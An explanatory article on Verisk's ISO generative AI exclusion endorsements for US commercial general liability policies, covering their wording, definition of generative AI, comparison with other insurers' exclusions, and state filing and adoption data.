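# Verisk's ISO generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance

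## What a general liability policy covers and why ISO wrote the exclusions

The ISO generative AI exclusions are optional standard wording that US insurers can attach to a business's liability policy to remove cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence, meaning software that produces text, images, code and similar material. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policies for American insurers and filed the exclusions with state regulators in July 2025. Two of the three forms, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, amend the commercial general liability policy. The third, CG 35 08, amends a separate policy part for products and completed work.

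### What the policy covers

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy covers a business when others, such as customers, neighbours or competitors, sue it over certain kinds of harm. The insurer pays the damages the business owes, up to a limit, and also pays for its lawyers. This duty to defend can matter as much as the cover for damages, because a lawsuit costs money even when it fails. The policy does not cover the business's own losses, such as a burnt warehouse, and it generally does not cover claims where the only harm is that someone else lost money.

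Coverage A applies to bodily injury and property damage, such as when a customer slips on a café's wet floor, breaks a wrist and sues. The harm must result from an accident, which the policy calls an "occurrence", and must happen while the policy is in force. Coverage A does not list permitted causes, so an insurer that wants to avoid covering a particular cause has to exclude it.

Coverage B works the other way round. It covers only a fixed list of offences, which the policy groups under the name "personal and advertising injury":

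- false arrest, detention or imprisonment
- malicious prosecution
- wrongful eviction, wrongful entry or invasion of private occupancy, by or for an owner or landlord
- slander, libel, or disparagement of someone's goods, products or services
- publishing material that violates a person's right of privacy
- using another's advertising idea in the insured's own advertisement
- infringing another's copyright, trade dress or slogan in the insured's own advertisement

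If a furniture shop runs an advertisement that falsely accuses a rival of selling stolen goods, and the rival sues for libel, Coverage B applies even though nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The last two offences cover only advertising, so a company that copies protected material into its product but not into its advertising isn't covered under them.

Insurers adjust this standard policy with endorsements, separate pages that change its terms, for example by adding or removing cover. ISO keeps many of them so that insurers can tailor the policy to different customers (PropertyCasualty360, *Commercial General Liability Endorsements*, 2003). ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is one page long and opens with a warning in capitals that it changes the policy.

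The exclusions are optional for the insurer, which may attach one to all, some or none of its CGL policies. A business can ask its insurer to drop or narrow the wording at renewal, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) advises, or look for another insurer.

### Who drafts the wording, and who uses it

Insurers set up ISO in 1971 as a joint, not-for-profit body, though its ownership has since changed. *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson* (2006), given to the US Senate Judiciary Committee when Thompson was a senior vice president at ISO, describes how the organization works. Earlier in the twentieth century, insurance cartels ran "stamping offices" that forced members to use common rates and forms. Under ISO's by-laws, by contrast, no insurer has to use anything ISO produces. In 1994 ISO ended insurers' power to decide which forms it would develop, and in 1997 it became a for-profit company.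 Insurers still attend its panels, but they have no vote and may not discuss prices, and ISO's lawyers also attend. Thompson was defending insurers' limited exemption from antitrust law, so he had good reason to stress insurers' independence.

ISO staff follow court decisions, legislation and new kinds of risk, then write a draft form and take it to advisory panels of insurers for comment. ISO then files the finished form with state regulators. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* describes a "Forms Incubator", a library of draft wording that the panels have already reviewed. Some of those drafts are moving toward filing, and others may never be filed.

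Insurers asked for tools to deal with the risk of generative AI, and two Verisk teams, Core Lines and Emerging Issues, wrote the endorsements in response, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance agents.

It is hard to measure how much ISO wording is in use. Insurance Journal's *How Do You Know If It's an ISO Policy Form?* (2024) notes that many insurers use pure ISO forms, usually with some endorsements of their own, and that even insurers that do not subscribe often use nearly identical language. Verisk says in its annual report for 2025 that its clients include all of the top 100 US property and casualty insurers for the lines of business it serves. Those clients may buy data or software and not forms, so the figure does not show what share of policies use ISO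 wording, but it does suggest that a new ISO form can easily reach the large insurers.

Thompson told the senators that once courts have interpreted a standard phrase, its meaning becomes more certain and the same dispute is less likely to recur. Courts have not yet interpreted the wording of a new exclusion.

### Silent AI and the example of cyber insurance

Until these forms appeared, the standard CGL policy did not mention AI. Coverage lawyers use the term "silent AI" for AI risk that a policy neither covers nor excludes by name. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that traditional policies absorbed AI-related losses because they contained no wording to the contrary. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* applies the term mostly outside general liability, to cyber policies and to technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover failures of software and technical services.

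The phrase copies an older one, "silent cyber". About twenty years ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies might cover hacking and data breaches, which nobody had priced. In the CGL policy, the problem was the Coverage B offence of publishing private material. It was unclear whether hackers exposing customers' data counted as publication, and whether it mattered who had published it. One court held that Zurich's CGL policy did not cover the claims against Sony, because the breach was the work of outside hackers, not Sony. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, courts elsewhere reached the opposite result on cyber and data claims.

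ISO responded first with an optional endorsement in its 2013 revision that deleted the privacy offence, and then with exclusions aimed at data breaches. Meanwhile, a separate market for standalone policies grew. Insurance Journal's *ISO Comments on CGL Endorsements for Data Breach Liability Exclusions* (2014) reports that ISO pointed to such policies, including one of its own with eight separate coverages for breaches and other cyber losses.

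Lyons and Fenwick both expect AI to follow the same path, only faster. The parallel is good on the commercial side, where exclusions and specialist policies tend to appear together. It is weaker on scope, because a data breach is a recognisable event, while generative AI is a tool that may play some part in an advertisement, a product design or a customer's phone call. Fenwick similarly calls AI risk more diffuse, since it can come from employees' routines and suppliers' software as well as from firms that sell AI.

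Insurers worry partly that AI will cause many losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which can pass an entire defective run where a human inspector might miss one bad unit. The insurer then faces thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little loss history from which to price that risk. Fenwick adds that they complain that AI systems are opaque and that it is hard to model what could go wrong.

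### The losses Verisk foresaw and the reasons it gave

Verisk had been considering such losses for some time. *Assessing the Liability Risks of Generative AI*, an undated Verisk slide presentation by Bragg and Scoblete with references up to 2023, describes them by type. Many fall outside the CGL policy, so it helps to sort them by the insurance that would ordinarily cover them.

| Loss that Verisk foresaw | Where it would ordinarily fall |
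|---|---|
| AI-assisted design or manufacturing leads to a defective product or building | Coverage A, if someone suffers injury or property damage |
| Output reproduces protected material | Coverage B, but only for certain infringements in the insured's advertisement |
| Output reveals private data or uses a person's likeness | Possibly Coverage B, unless a data exclusion applies |
| Output contains convincing falsehoods ("hallucinations") | Coverage B if they defame someone; often no CGL cover if they only cost someone money |
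| Flawed legal or financial advice | Professional liability insurance |
| Errors or omissions in compliance reports | Directors and officers insurance |
| Mistakes in patient care | Medical malpractice insurance |

Bragg and Scoblete also listed biased decisions, deepfakes, cloned voices and AI-written malware. They wondered whether AI would make lawsuits cheaper to bring and more likely to succeed, and they closed with "horizon" risks such as an intelligence explosion. They thought human review and product testing could reduce the danger but not eliminate it, partly because a business may not know that a company further up its supply chain has used generative AI.

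Most AI lawsuits so far concern harms that the CGL policy does not cover or covers only narrowly. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found AI-related suits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, and patent infringement is not on the Coverage B list. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told the magazine that most of the litigation had concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. The growth in lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of what general liability insurers stand to lose. But some suits allege bodily injury, which Coverage A insures. Big “I” mentions a lawsuit in which parents alleged that information from a chatbot had contributed to their child's death by suicide.

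Joseph Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, said in an interview in National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* that Verisk had no specific risk scenarios in mind. It responded to a new technology with an exclusion that "lasers out generative AI". The aim was to give insurers a choice. Those with enough in-house expertise could keep covering AI under their general liability policies, those without it could adopt the exclusion, and specialist insurers would fill the gaps in coverage. This partly explains why the forms are based on the technology involved rather than on a kind of accident or business.

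Lam gave Insurance Journal two further reasons in July 2026. Generative AI creates exposures that were "never contemplated before", and an insurer has to be willing to accept an exposure for the premium it collects. Without exclusions, he argued, underwriters might refuse to cover a customer at all. That is a real possibility for a business whose AI use frightens insurers, and a CGL policy with the exclusion would be better for it than no policy. The argument is less convincing for a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot, because insurers would probably compete to cover it anyway. McMullin said that broad exclusions can make a policy harder to sell, and that some insurers may prefer to charge for the risk.

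### Clarification or reduction?

Lam's remark about exposures never contemplated raises the question of whether the ordinary CGL policy covered injury from generative AI before anyone attached an exclusion.

In an October 2025 analysis published by PropertyCasualty360, FC&S, a reference service on policy wording, wrote that ISO's general liability products are not intended to cover generative AI exposure and that ISO was adding the exclusions to "clarify this intent". It also wrote that attaching any of the forms will generally reduce coverage, because the coverage "was not previously specifically excluded". These statements are in tension, because an exclusion can reduce coverage only if the policy would otherwise cover some of these claims.

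The two statements can both be true if one is about what the drafters had in mind and the other is about what the policy's wording covers. A café's policy covers a customer scalded by a new type of coffee machine that no drafter had heard of, because Coverage A applies to accidental injuries whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. In a dispute the wording usually matters more, so an unwritten intention to exclude AI is of little use to an insurer. Jones Day notes that courts give policy terms their plain meaning to an ordinary person and read exclusions narrowly.

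Lawyers who act for policyholders use the second statement's logic to argue that an insurer doesn't need to exclude what a policy does not cover. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* says the rush to add exclusions tends to suggest that policies without them may cover AI-related claims. Policyholder Pulse's blog post *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* adds that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that the earlier wording was broader.

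An insurer can reply that it added the exclusion out of caution, to avoid a lawsuit over something it believes it never covered. The FC&S sentence also deserves limited weight, because FC&S is a commentator, not the drafter. It reads like a stock description of any new exclusion, since FC&S used nearly the same sentence about ISO's new human trafficking exclusion in the same article.

Better evidence comes from ISO's explanation of its data breach exclusions a decade earlier, which Advisen's *Coming soon to a CGL policy near you* quotes. There too, ISO said that the older forms had "not necessarily contemplated" the losses and conceded that the change "may be considered a reduction" in cover, at least where a breach led to a publication that violated someone's privacy. ISO evidently held both positions at once. On the wording alone, the policyholders' lawyers have the better argument for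 any AI claim that otherwise fits Coverage A or Coverage B. A policy that doesn't mention AI still doesn't cover a claim that fits neither, such as one for a customer's purely financial loss from a chatbot's bad advice.

The answer matters most for policies businesses have already bought. Many CGL policies are "occurrence" policies, which apply to injury that happens during the policy period even if the lawsuit comes years later. A company with a generative AI exclusion in its 2026 policy may still have a 2023 policy without one. Policyholder Pulse points out that if the company is sued over earlier harm, it could turn to that older policy, perhaps with the same insurer.

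## What the three forms say and how they define generative AI

Each of the three forms adds an exclusion and the same definition of "generative artificial intelligence" to the policy. The forms differ in which part of the policy they change and which harms they exclude.

| Form | What it changes | Harms it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL policy, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
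| CG 40 48 | CGL policy, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate Products/Completed Operations coverage part | Bodily injury and property damage |

Suppose a toy company uses a chatbot to write an advertisement that defames a competitor, and also uses generative AI to design a toy that cuts a child's hand. If its policy includes CG 40 48, the company probably loses cover for the libel claim but keeps it for the child's injury. With CG 40 47, the company probably loses cover for both. None of the three forms excludes AI-related injury from a CGL policy while leaving AI-related libel covered, so an insurer that wants that result has to write its own wording.

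CG 35 08 amends a coverage part other than the CGL one. A coverage part is a self-contained block of insurance with its own promises and exclusions. Verisk's own description, printed in Insurance Journal (2026), also assigns the form to that other part. Policyholder Pulse, however, describes all three endorsements as optional additions to CGL policies. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) does the same, although it goes on to give the form's scope correctly. A reader of these descriptions could wrongly conclude that CG 35 08 is a lighter exclusion that an insurer might offer an ordinary business.

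The Products/Completed Operations part insures harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished, such as a roof that collapses a year after the roofer left. Some businesses buy it on its own. An ordinary CGL policy already covers such harm under Coverage A, so an insurer cannot use CG 35 08 to remove AI-related product claims from that policy. Of the three forms, only CG 40 47 would do that, and it also removes coverage for every other AI-related injury. The layout of CG 35 08 may add to the confusion, because ISO printed "Commercial General Liability" at the top of the page, above the line that names the coverage part.

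The forms introduce the definition slightly differently. In CG 35 08, it applies only "for the purposes of this endorsement". CG 40 48 has no such limit and adds the definition to the policy's general list, so if an insurer later adds an endorsement that restores some AI cover and uses the same defined term, ISO's definition will probably apply there too.

### The operative sentence

The exclusion in CG 40 47, whose text PropertyCasualty360 reproduces, is very short. It removes cover for any injury to people or damage to property "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". A second sentence does the same for personal and advertising injury. The term is in inner quotation marks because the policy defines it.

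The sentence doesn't specify what anyone must do with generative AI, such as use, develop, sell or rely on it. It also doesn't specify whose AI must be involved. The insured's own chatbot could trigger the exclusion, but read literally, so could a supplier's design software or a program that the injured person consulted. For example, if a homeowner follows a chatbot's bad advice on setting up a ladder, falls and sues the ladder's manufacturer, the manufacturer's insurer could at least argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the manufacturer had nothing to do with the chatbot. Many courts would probably resist that result, but because the form doesn't list the persons whose AI counts, they would have to find another basis for limiting the exclusion.

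The form also sets no minimum for how much of the work the AI must have done, and it makes no exception for output that a person checked. The broker Gallagher gives construction companies the example of an AI-assisted shop drawing (the detailed plan from which a fabricator makes a building component) with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Gallagher warns that the insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing. The strength of that argument depends mostly on how a court reads "arising out of".

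The missing verb could help either side. An insurer can argue that ISO left the sentence open to cover every kind of involvement. A policyholder can answer that software by itself injures nobody, so the exclusion applies only when the harm comes from what the system produced, not from a decision a person made with its help. The insurer's reading is closer to the text, but courts read exclusions narrowly, so the policyholder's reading could prevail where it is reasonable.

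ISO's drafters could write in much more detail when they wanted to. The same filing included CG 40 51, an exclusion for assault and battery, which PropertyCasualty360 also reproduces. It removes cover for injury arising out of:

- any "actual, alleged or threatened" assault or battery, "committed by anyone"
- anything an insured does or fails to do in connection with preventing or suppressing one
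- negligence in hiring, training, supervising or retaining the person responsible, among other failings, if the insured is or was legally responsible for that person

If a customer sues a bar because it hired a violent bouncer and failed to supervise him, the last item prevents the bar from arguing that the suit is about carelessness rather than battery. The AI forms contain nothing similar about failing to check a chatbot's answers or choosing an unsuitable model. They also lack the word "alleged", so a policyholder could argue that the exclusions apply only if generative AI actually played a part, even if the claimant asserts that it did.

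A policyholder's lawyer could use the contrast to argue that ISO knows how to exclude negligent supervision and chose not to do so here. The argument is fair but modest. The insurer will reply that "arising out of" is broad enough to make the list unnecessary, and a court may give little weight to a form that isn't attached to the policy in dispute. The AI forms are drafted more carefully in one respect, because they define generative AI. CG 40 51 does not define assault or battery, so FC&S used a dictionary to explain them.

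Some published summaries of the AI exclusion add words that are not in ISO's text. Gallagher and Fenwick both describe it as applying to harm "arising out of, or attributable to," generative AI, but ISO's text does not include "or attributable to." The two summaries use almost identical sentences, so they may share a source and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Gallagher also adds the word "use" when it describes losses arising from the "use" of generative AI. "Attributable to" favors the insurer by giving it another phrase to rely on, while "use" favors the policyholder because it suggests that somebody must have used the tool.

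### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition first requires generative AI to be a "machine-based learning system or model". The word "learning" leaves out software that only follows rules a programmer wrote, such as a telephone menu that plays recorded messages. A model is the trained program, and a system can include the software around it. Both count, so it makes little difference whether a business runs its own model or subscribes to an application that somebody else built on one.

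The system or model must also be "trained on data". This is true of practically all machine learning, so the phrase narrows the definition very little. Many AI products stop learning before customers start to use them, and a policyholder might argue that such a product is no longer a "learning system". The phrase may settle that technical point, since past training seems to be enough.

The next words, "with the ability to create content or responses", make the definition depend on what the system can do rather than what it was doing when the harm occurred. For example, a business may use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, only to sort invoices into two piles. The model still meets the definition because it is able to create content.

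"Responses" is the hardest word to interpret. "Content" suggests something a person can read, watch, hear or run, but a response might be any output that follows an input, including a yes or a no. On that reading, the definition covers nearly all machine learning, and the word "generative" no longer narrows it. A narrower reading treats a response as something the system composes, such as a chatbot's answer. This fits the verb "create" better, and it also fits what Joseph Lam of Verisk said about the aim of singling out generative AI. But the wording doesn't rule out the broader reading.

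The definition gives an open-ended list of examples, "including but not limited to text, images, audio, video or code". A three-dimensional design for a machine part is surely content, though it is not on the list. It is less clear whether a robot arm's movements are content, although the commands that produce them may be code.

### The definitions Verisk drew on

Verisk told Big "I" that it based the wording on "existing definitions provided by government sources and NAIC definitions". The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators write model rules. Its definitions appear in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), a bulletin about how insurers themselves should use AI. The bulletin defines generative AI as systems that generate data, text, images, sounds or video "similar to, but not a direct copy of, pre-existing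 data or content".

ISO's definition omits the NAIC's language about copying, which separates generating new content from retrieving stored content, as a search engine does when it returns an old photograph. Without that language, only the verb "create" in ISO's definition makes that distinction. But the omission helps insurers, because a policyholder cannot argue that an image generator's exact copy of a protected photograph falls outside the definition.

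The NAIC bulletin also helps interpret "responses", because it defines "AI System" and "Predictive Model" separately. Its definition of "AI System" is broad and includes systems that make predictions and recommendations. Its definition of "Predictive Model" concerns finding patterns in past data to predict outcomes. Verisk therefore had a much wider definition available and chose to build on a narrower term. That choice is good evidence of what the drafters meant, though the policy's own words count for more.

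Big "I" does not report which government sources Verisk used, but Utah's law is a plausible candidate. The definition in the Utah Legislature's *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the same phrase, "is trained on data", but also requires that the system interact with a person and produce unscripted outputs that resemble a human's, with "limited or no human oversight". Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) reports that Utah narrowed the definition further a year later, requiring a system "designed to simulate human conversation".

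Those conditions made sense for Utah, which was deciding when a business must tell consumers that they are dealing with AI. ISO kept none of them, so its definition includes a program that writes code without talking to anyone and a system whose every output an employee checks. Careful review may reduce accidents, but it does not take the tool outside the definition.

Another Utah law, *Utah Statutes § 53-25-901* (2025), is closer to ISO's text. It covers technology that can create content "such as text, audio, image, or video" by applying patterns it has found in large volumes of data. Utah enacted it in the year ISO filed its forms, so the similarity may come from common sources rather than borrowing. ISO's definition doesn't require large volumes of data, so a small model trained on one company's records can qualify.

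Some definitions used by insurance specialists in London are also limited by references to a user's inputs or prompts. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a law firm's slides for the Lloyd's insurance market, quotes one definition in which the system produces content "in response to user inputs" and another that refers to "user prompts". ISO's definition does not require a prompt, so a program that drafts replies to customers' emails before any employee asks for them would easily meet it. Under the London definitions, someone might dispute whether the customer's email was a user's input.

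### Five tools tested against the definition

A modern chatbot most clearly fits the definition because it is a trained model that writes text. One used by a hardware shop might, for example, injure a customer by telling her to mix two cleaning products that give off harmful fumes. Some older chatbots only match a question to one of several answers that staff wrote in advance. If the matching follows fixed rules, the chatbot is not a learning system. If it learned the matching from data, the case depends on whether selecting a ready-made answer counts as creating a response.

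A coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, is also clearly generative AI, because the definition names code. The agent's ability to act doesn't change this, since the model directs those actions by producing text or code. Linking an injury to a coding agent is harder. For example, an agent may write one function in a lift's control software, engineers may then revise it for years, and the lift may fail for reasons that are hard to trace.

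It is uncertain whether the definition covers a spam filter. A traditional filter learns from examples of wanted and unwanted mail, then labels each new message. Suppose a shop's filter discards a supplier's warning that a batch of heaters can catch fire, the shop keeps selling them, and a house burns down. The shop's insurer could argue that the filter's label is a "response". The better view is that a traditional filter falls outside the definition, because it sorts messages and creates nothing. Big “I” similarly distinguishes generative AI from ordinary AI that processes data and makes decisions. In materials from an NAIC (2026) working group, a speaker makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which "creates something as it goes", and models that answer a specific question.

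However, a software company can build a spam filter that does the same job and makes the same mistake using a large language model. Because that model has the ability to create text, the filter probably meets the definition. Two shops with identical losses could therefore get different coverage decisions because of a technical choice that neither shop made or knew about.

The defect-detecting camera raises the same problem, and it matters more for general liability because defective products injure people. Lyons used such a system to illustrate the danger of many identical losses at once. If the camera's software only marks each item as good or bad, it is probably not generative AI, and the ISO exclusion probably doesn't apply to the resulting injuries. An insurer that adopted CG 40 47 to avoid such losses may therefore still cover them. The exclusion could apply if the software uses a general-purpose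 model that can also describe images in words.

In a word processor with built-in AI, only the AI feature is trained on data. If an employee asks the feature to write an advertisement and the result libels a rival, the case is as clear as the chatbot example. If the employee writes every word and never opens the feature, its presence shouldn't matter, because the libel did not arise out of it. In other cases, the feature only finishes a sentence or rewrites a clause. It still creates text, so the definition is probably satisfied, and the dispute would be over whether the libel arose out of those few words. Crawford describes a similar problem with an email program that suggests a reply containing a crucial error. He was discussing AI exclusions in professional liability policies, but ISO's forms have no exception for small contributions either.

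### How other insurers word their exclusions

Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions, and comparing them with ISO's shows which of these uncertainties better drafting could have avoided. The best known is W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* explains that Berkley intended it for policies covering company directors and officers, professional errors, and fiduciaries such as the managers of employee benefit plans, so it is not a direct alternative to the ISO forms, which are for general liability policies. Policyholder Pulse also quotes exclusion wording from Hamilton Insurance Group.

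| Wording | Link to the loss | Technology | Acts named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | "Arising out of" | Generative AI | None |
| Berkley | "Based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Almost any AI | Actual or alleged use, deployment or development, and several others |
| Hamilton | "Based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Generative AI that responds to user prompts | Use |

Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including predictions, recommendations and decisions. It plainly includes spam filters and defect-detecting cameras. Policyholder Pulse notes that the definition, read literally, would include machine assistance that companies have used for years. ISO's exclusion is narrower, which is good for policyholders, but its scope is less certain.

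Berkley also answers questions that ISO leaves open. Its exclusion applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", which clearly includes tools used by suppliers or strangers. Insurance Journal reports that it also extends to a business's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, and to the adequacy of the business's own AI policies. Berkley's form clearly removes nearly all cover for AI, while ISO's probably leaves more, though companies can't be sure how much until courts have ruled.

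Hamilton's exclusion is harsher than ISO's because it applies with a weaker link to the loss: "in any way involving" seems to require hardly any connection. Its definition of the technology is narrower, since the system must respond to a user's prompt. It also names examples, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Bard. These make ordinary cases easy to recognise, but product names date quickly, and Google has already renamed Bard. ISO's definition should last longer because it names no products.

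Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports on a webinar by Insuraviews, which analyses insurers' filings with state regulators. The presenters found that many AI exclusions follow ISO's definition, while some insurers write definitions that mention large language models, image generators and autonomous agents. They also noted that the definitions do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from those of outside suppliers, and they expect this to produce a "broad sweep" when claims arrive. Big "I" adds that at least one insurer has released an absolute exclusion of its own, and it tells agents to check the form number and edition date before assuming that an exclusion is ISO's.

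## How the forms were filed with states and taken up by insurers

Each US state regulates the insurance sold there, so insurers generally cannot use a new form until it has been filed with the state. ISO sends the same package to regulators across the country in what the industry calls a multistate filing. Each insurer then decides whether and when to start using the forms.

### The filings of 2025

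ISO announces each step to its customers in numbered notices called circulars, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) summarises. On 17 July 2025, ISO announced that it was submitting two general liability filings. The forms filing, GL-2025-OFR25, contained the new endorsements. The rules filing, GL-2025-ORU25, changed the manual insurers follow when using them. ISO proposed that both take effect on 1 January 2026, but only "in jurisdictions where ISO establishes an effective date".

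According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), ISO supplied final copies of the endorsements on 5 August, along with a sample notice that insurers could send to policyholders. ISO warned that it was not yet putting the forms into force anywhere, but mistakenly cited the filing for umbrella policies. It corrected the mistake two days later (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

On 25 August, ISO announced that the forms would take effect on 1 January 2026 in 11 "additional" jurisdictions, which implies there was an earlier group. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists the 11 as Delaware, Florida, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Puerto Rico, South Carolina and Washington.

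The Texas Department of Insurance accepted the rules filing on 30 October 2025. The department's entry describes a new rule to accommodate the endorsements in a companion forms filing, so the date doesn't prove when Texas cleared the AI wording itself.

In its July circulars, ISO cautioned that the filing had "not yet been approved" in California and that it was "not yet implementing" the filing everywhere else. This suggests that ISO needed a decision from the regulator in California, while elsewhere the next announcement would come from ISO. California has a strong tradition of prior approval. Since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988, insurers there have needed the insurance commissioner's approval before changing most property and casualty rates.

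ISO put the same caution on a commercial property filing that August, so the caution does not show that California objected to AI exclusions. California may also just take longer. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) lists the 48 jurisdictions for which ISO announced its next CGL revision, starting on 1 October 2026, and California, New York and Hawaii are not among them.

### Which date counts

The "01 26" printed after each form's number identifies the version of the wording, not the day the exclusion took effect.

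| Date | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edition date | ISO | 01 26 |
| Proposed date | ISO, when it files | 1 January 2026 |
| Date in force in a state | ISO, or each insurer where ISO sets no date | 1 January 2026 in Delaware |
| Insurer's own start date | The insurer | 1 June 2026 for one AIG business in Oregon |

States with the same start date can apply it differently. In Delaware and five other states, the forms are available for policies "written" on or after 1 January 2026, while in Florida and four other jurisdictions they are available for policies "effective" on or after that date. If an insurer issues a policy on 15 December 2025 for cover starting on 10 January 2026, then on the ordinary meaning of those words, it can use the new forms in Florida but not in Delaware.

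In some places ISO sets no date. For umbrella forms in Pennsylvania, for example, each insurer that chooses to use a revision picks its own date (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

An insurer may also start using the forms later than ISO's date. AIG's *CPP 2604 Majesco Policy System Change Mgt Release Notes* (2026), a bulletin for users of one of its policy systems, adds the three AI forms for Oregon from 1 June 2026, five months after their edition date. An Oregon bakery that renewed a policy through that system in March 2026 would normally not face the exclusion before March 2027.

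### How a form reaches a policy

Many insurers authorise ISO to file on their behalf. Once a form that ISO filed takes effect in a state, these insurers may be able to use it there without filing anything themselves. They file only if they want a later effective date, want different wording or want to opt out of the revision. Other insurers use ISO's wording but have to file the form themselves in each state where they want to use it.

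Filing a form doesn't commit an insurer to using it. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" and gives several reasons to file one early. An insurer may want a group of exclusions ready for new risks, then apply them only to its most hazardous customers. It may also want to start the state's review period, because under what Big "I" calls "file-and-use" laws, an insurer can treat a form as approved if the state does not reject it within a set time.

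The last step is to add the form to an individual policy. In AIG's system, ISO's new war exclusion attaches automatically to every CGL policy in Oregon, but the AI exclusions from the same ISO package are optional, and someone has to select them. An insurer can therefore adopt the whole package and still use the AI forms rarely or never.

AIG's staff must also attach the notice to policyholders by hand, so customers may not get a letter about the change. Big "I" advises agents to compare any unfamiliar form at renewal with the previous version of the policy.

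### What the adoption counts measure

Nobody has published a count of policies that contain the ISO exclusions, and observers have counted filings instead. Joseph Lam of Verisk told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions.

An insurer that adopted ISO's package may not have wanted the AI forms. The package also contained exclusions for assault and battery, human trafficking and punitive damages, an updated war exclusion and a change to the definition of personal and advertising injury (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). An insurer of nightclubs, for example, might adopt it mainly for the assault and battery exclusion.

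Trades Coverage, an insurance seller and marketplace, searched for AI exclusions in SERFF, the electronic system through which insurers send filings to most states, and in Florida's separate I-File system. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026, and by the end of July every state except Minnesota had at least one record.

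Each record is an entry for an exclusion in one state, regardless of how many policies include it. An insurer that files one form in 30 states can create 30 records before it sells any policies with the exclusion, while one record could allow a large insurer to attach the form to 50,000 policies. "In force" means only that the insurer may now use the wording in that state.

A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), makes a claim about policies in its headline, but its text cites the 2,369 records and gives no number of policies. The headline may well be true, because one big insurer could add the exclusion to thousands of policies by itself, but the filing data can't establish it.

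Besides ISO's CGL forms, the records also include exclusions that insurers wrote themselves and exclusions for umbrella, package, businessowners, and errors-and-omissions policies. Rosanes traces the exclusions to six standard forms that ISO published in July 2025, but those forms can't account for all of them. ISO did not expect to file its own businessowners version until the second half of 2026, so most of the businessowners records up to July probably contain insurers' own wording.

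The count is too low in other respects. It leaves out the non-admitted market, where insurers cover unusual risks and generally don't have to file their forms. It may also miss insurers that rely on ISO's filing and submit nothing themselves.

Rosanes names five large insurers that had filed AI exclusions by April 2026: AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W. R. Berkley. Some may have used ISO's wording and others their own. Rosanes doesn't distinguish between them, which matters because Berkley's own exclusion is much broader than ISO's.

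Insuraviews, the filings analyst whose webinar Big "I" reported on, studied more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Regulators had approved over 41% of the generative AI exclusions among them and disapproved less than 1%. The rest were probably still pending, or came from states where a form can take effect without formal approval. One presenter said they would normally expect far more disapprovals for something so new, and concluded that regulators see the exclusions as an ordinary tool for managing risk.

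The few filings that regulators rejected had overly broad exclusions, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, wording that removed the duty to defend, or conflicts with new state AI laws. ISO's forms define generative AI and do not mention defence, which may have helped them win approval, but a regulator could still object to their breadth.

Insuraviews also found that seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings, and that Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. A few companies that file in many states can make the exclusions look more widely adopted than they are. The presenters thought the pattern looked like "a coordinated market adjustment", but they also pointed to ISO's influence. ISO's influence is the simpler explanation, since insurers that draw on the same standard text will file similar exclusions at about the same time without any agreement.

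### Why insurers attach the forms or leave them off

Lam argues that without the exclusions, underwriters might turn customers away. McMullin of Lathrop GPM told Insurance Journal that, based on history, she expected insurers to quickly adopt some version of an AI exclusion in most types of cover. She added that policyholders may have the most influence over how many insurers do so, through the policies they buy and the terms they negotiate at renewal. Policyholders may be gaining bargaining power, since Big "I" describes a softening market, in which insurers compete harder for customers.

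John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, which arranges insurance for businesses, has argued against broad exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that he warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach. He said there had been very few claims so far and that Marsh wanted to understand how AI losses might accumulate.

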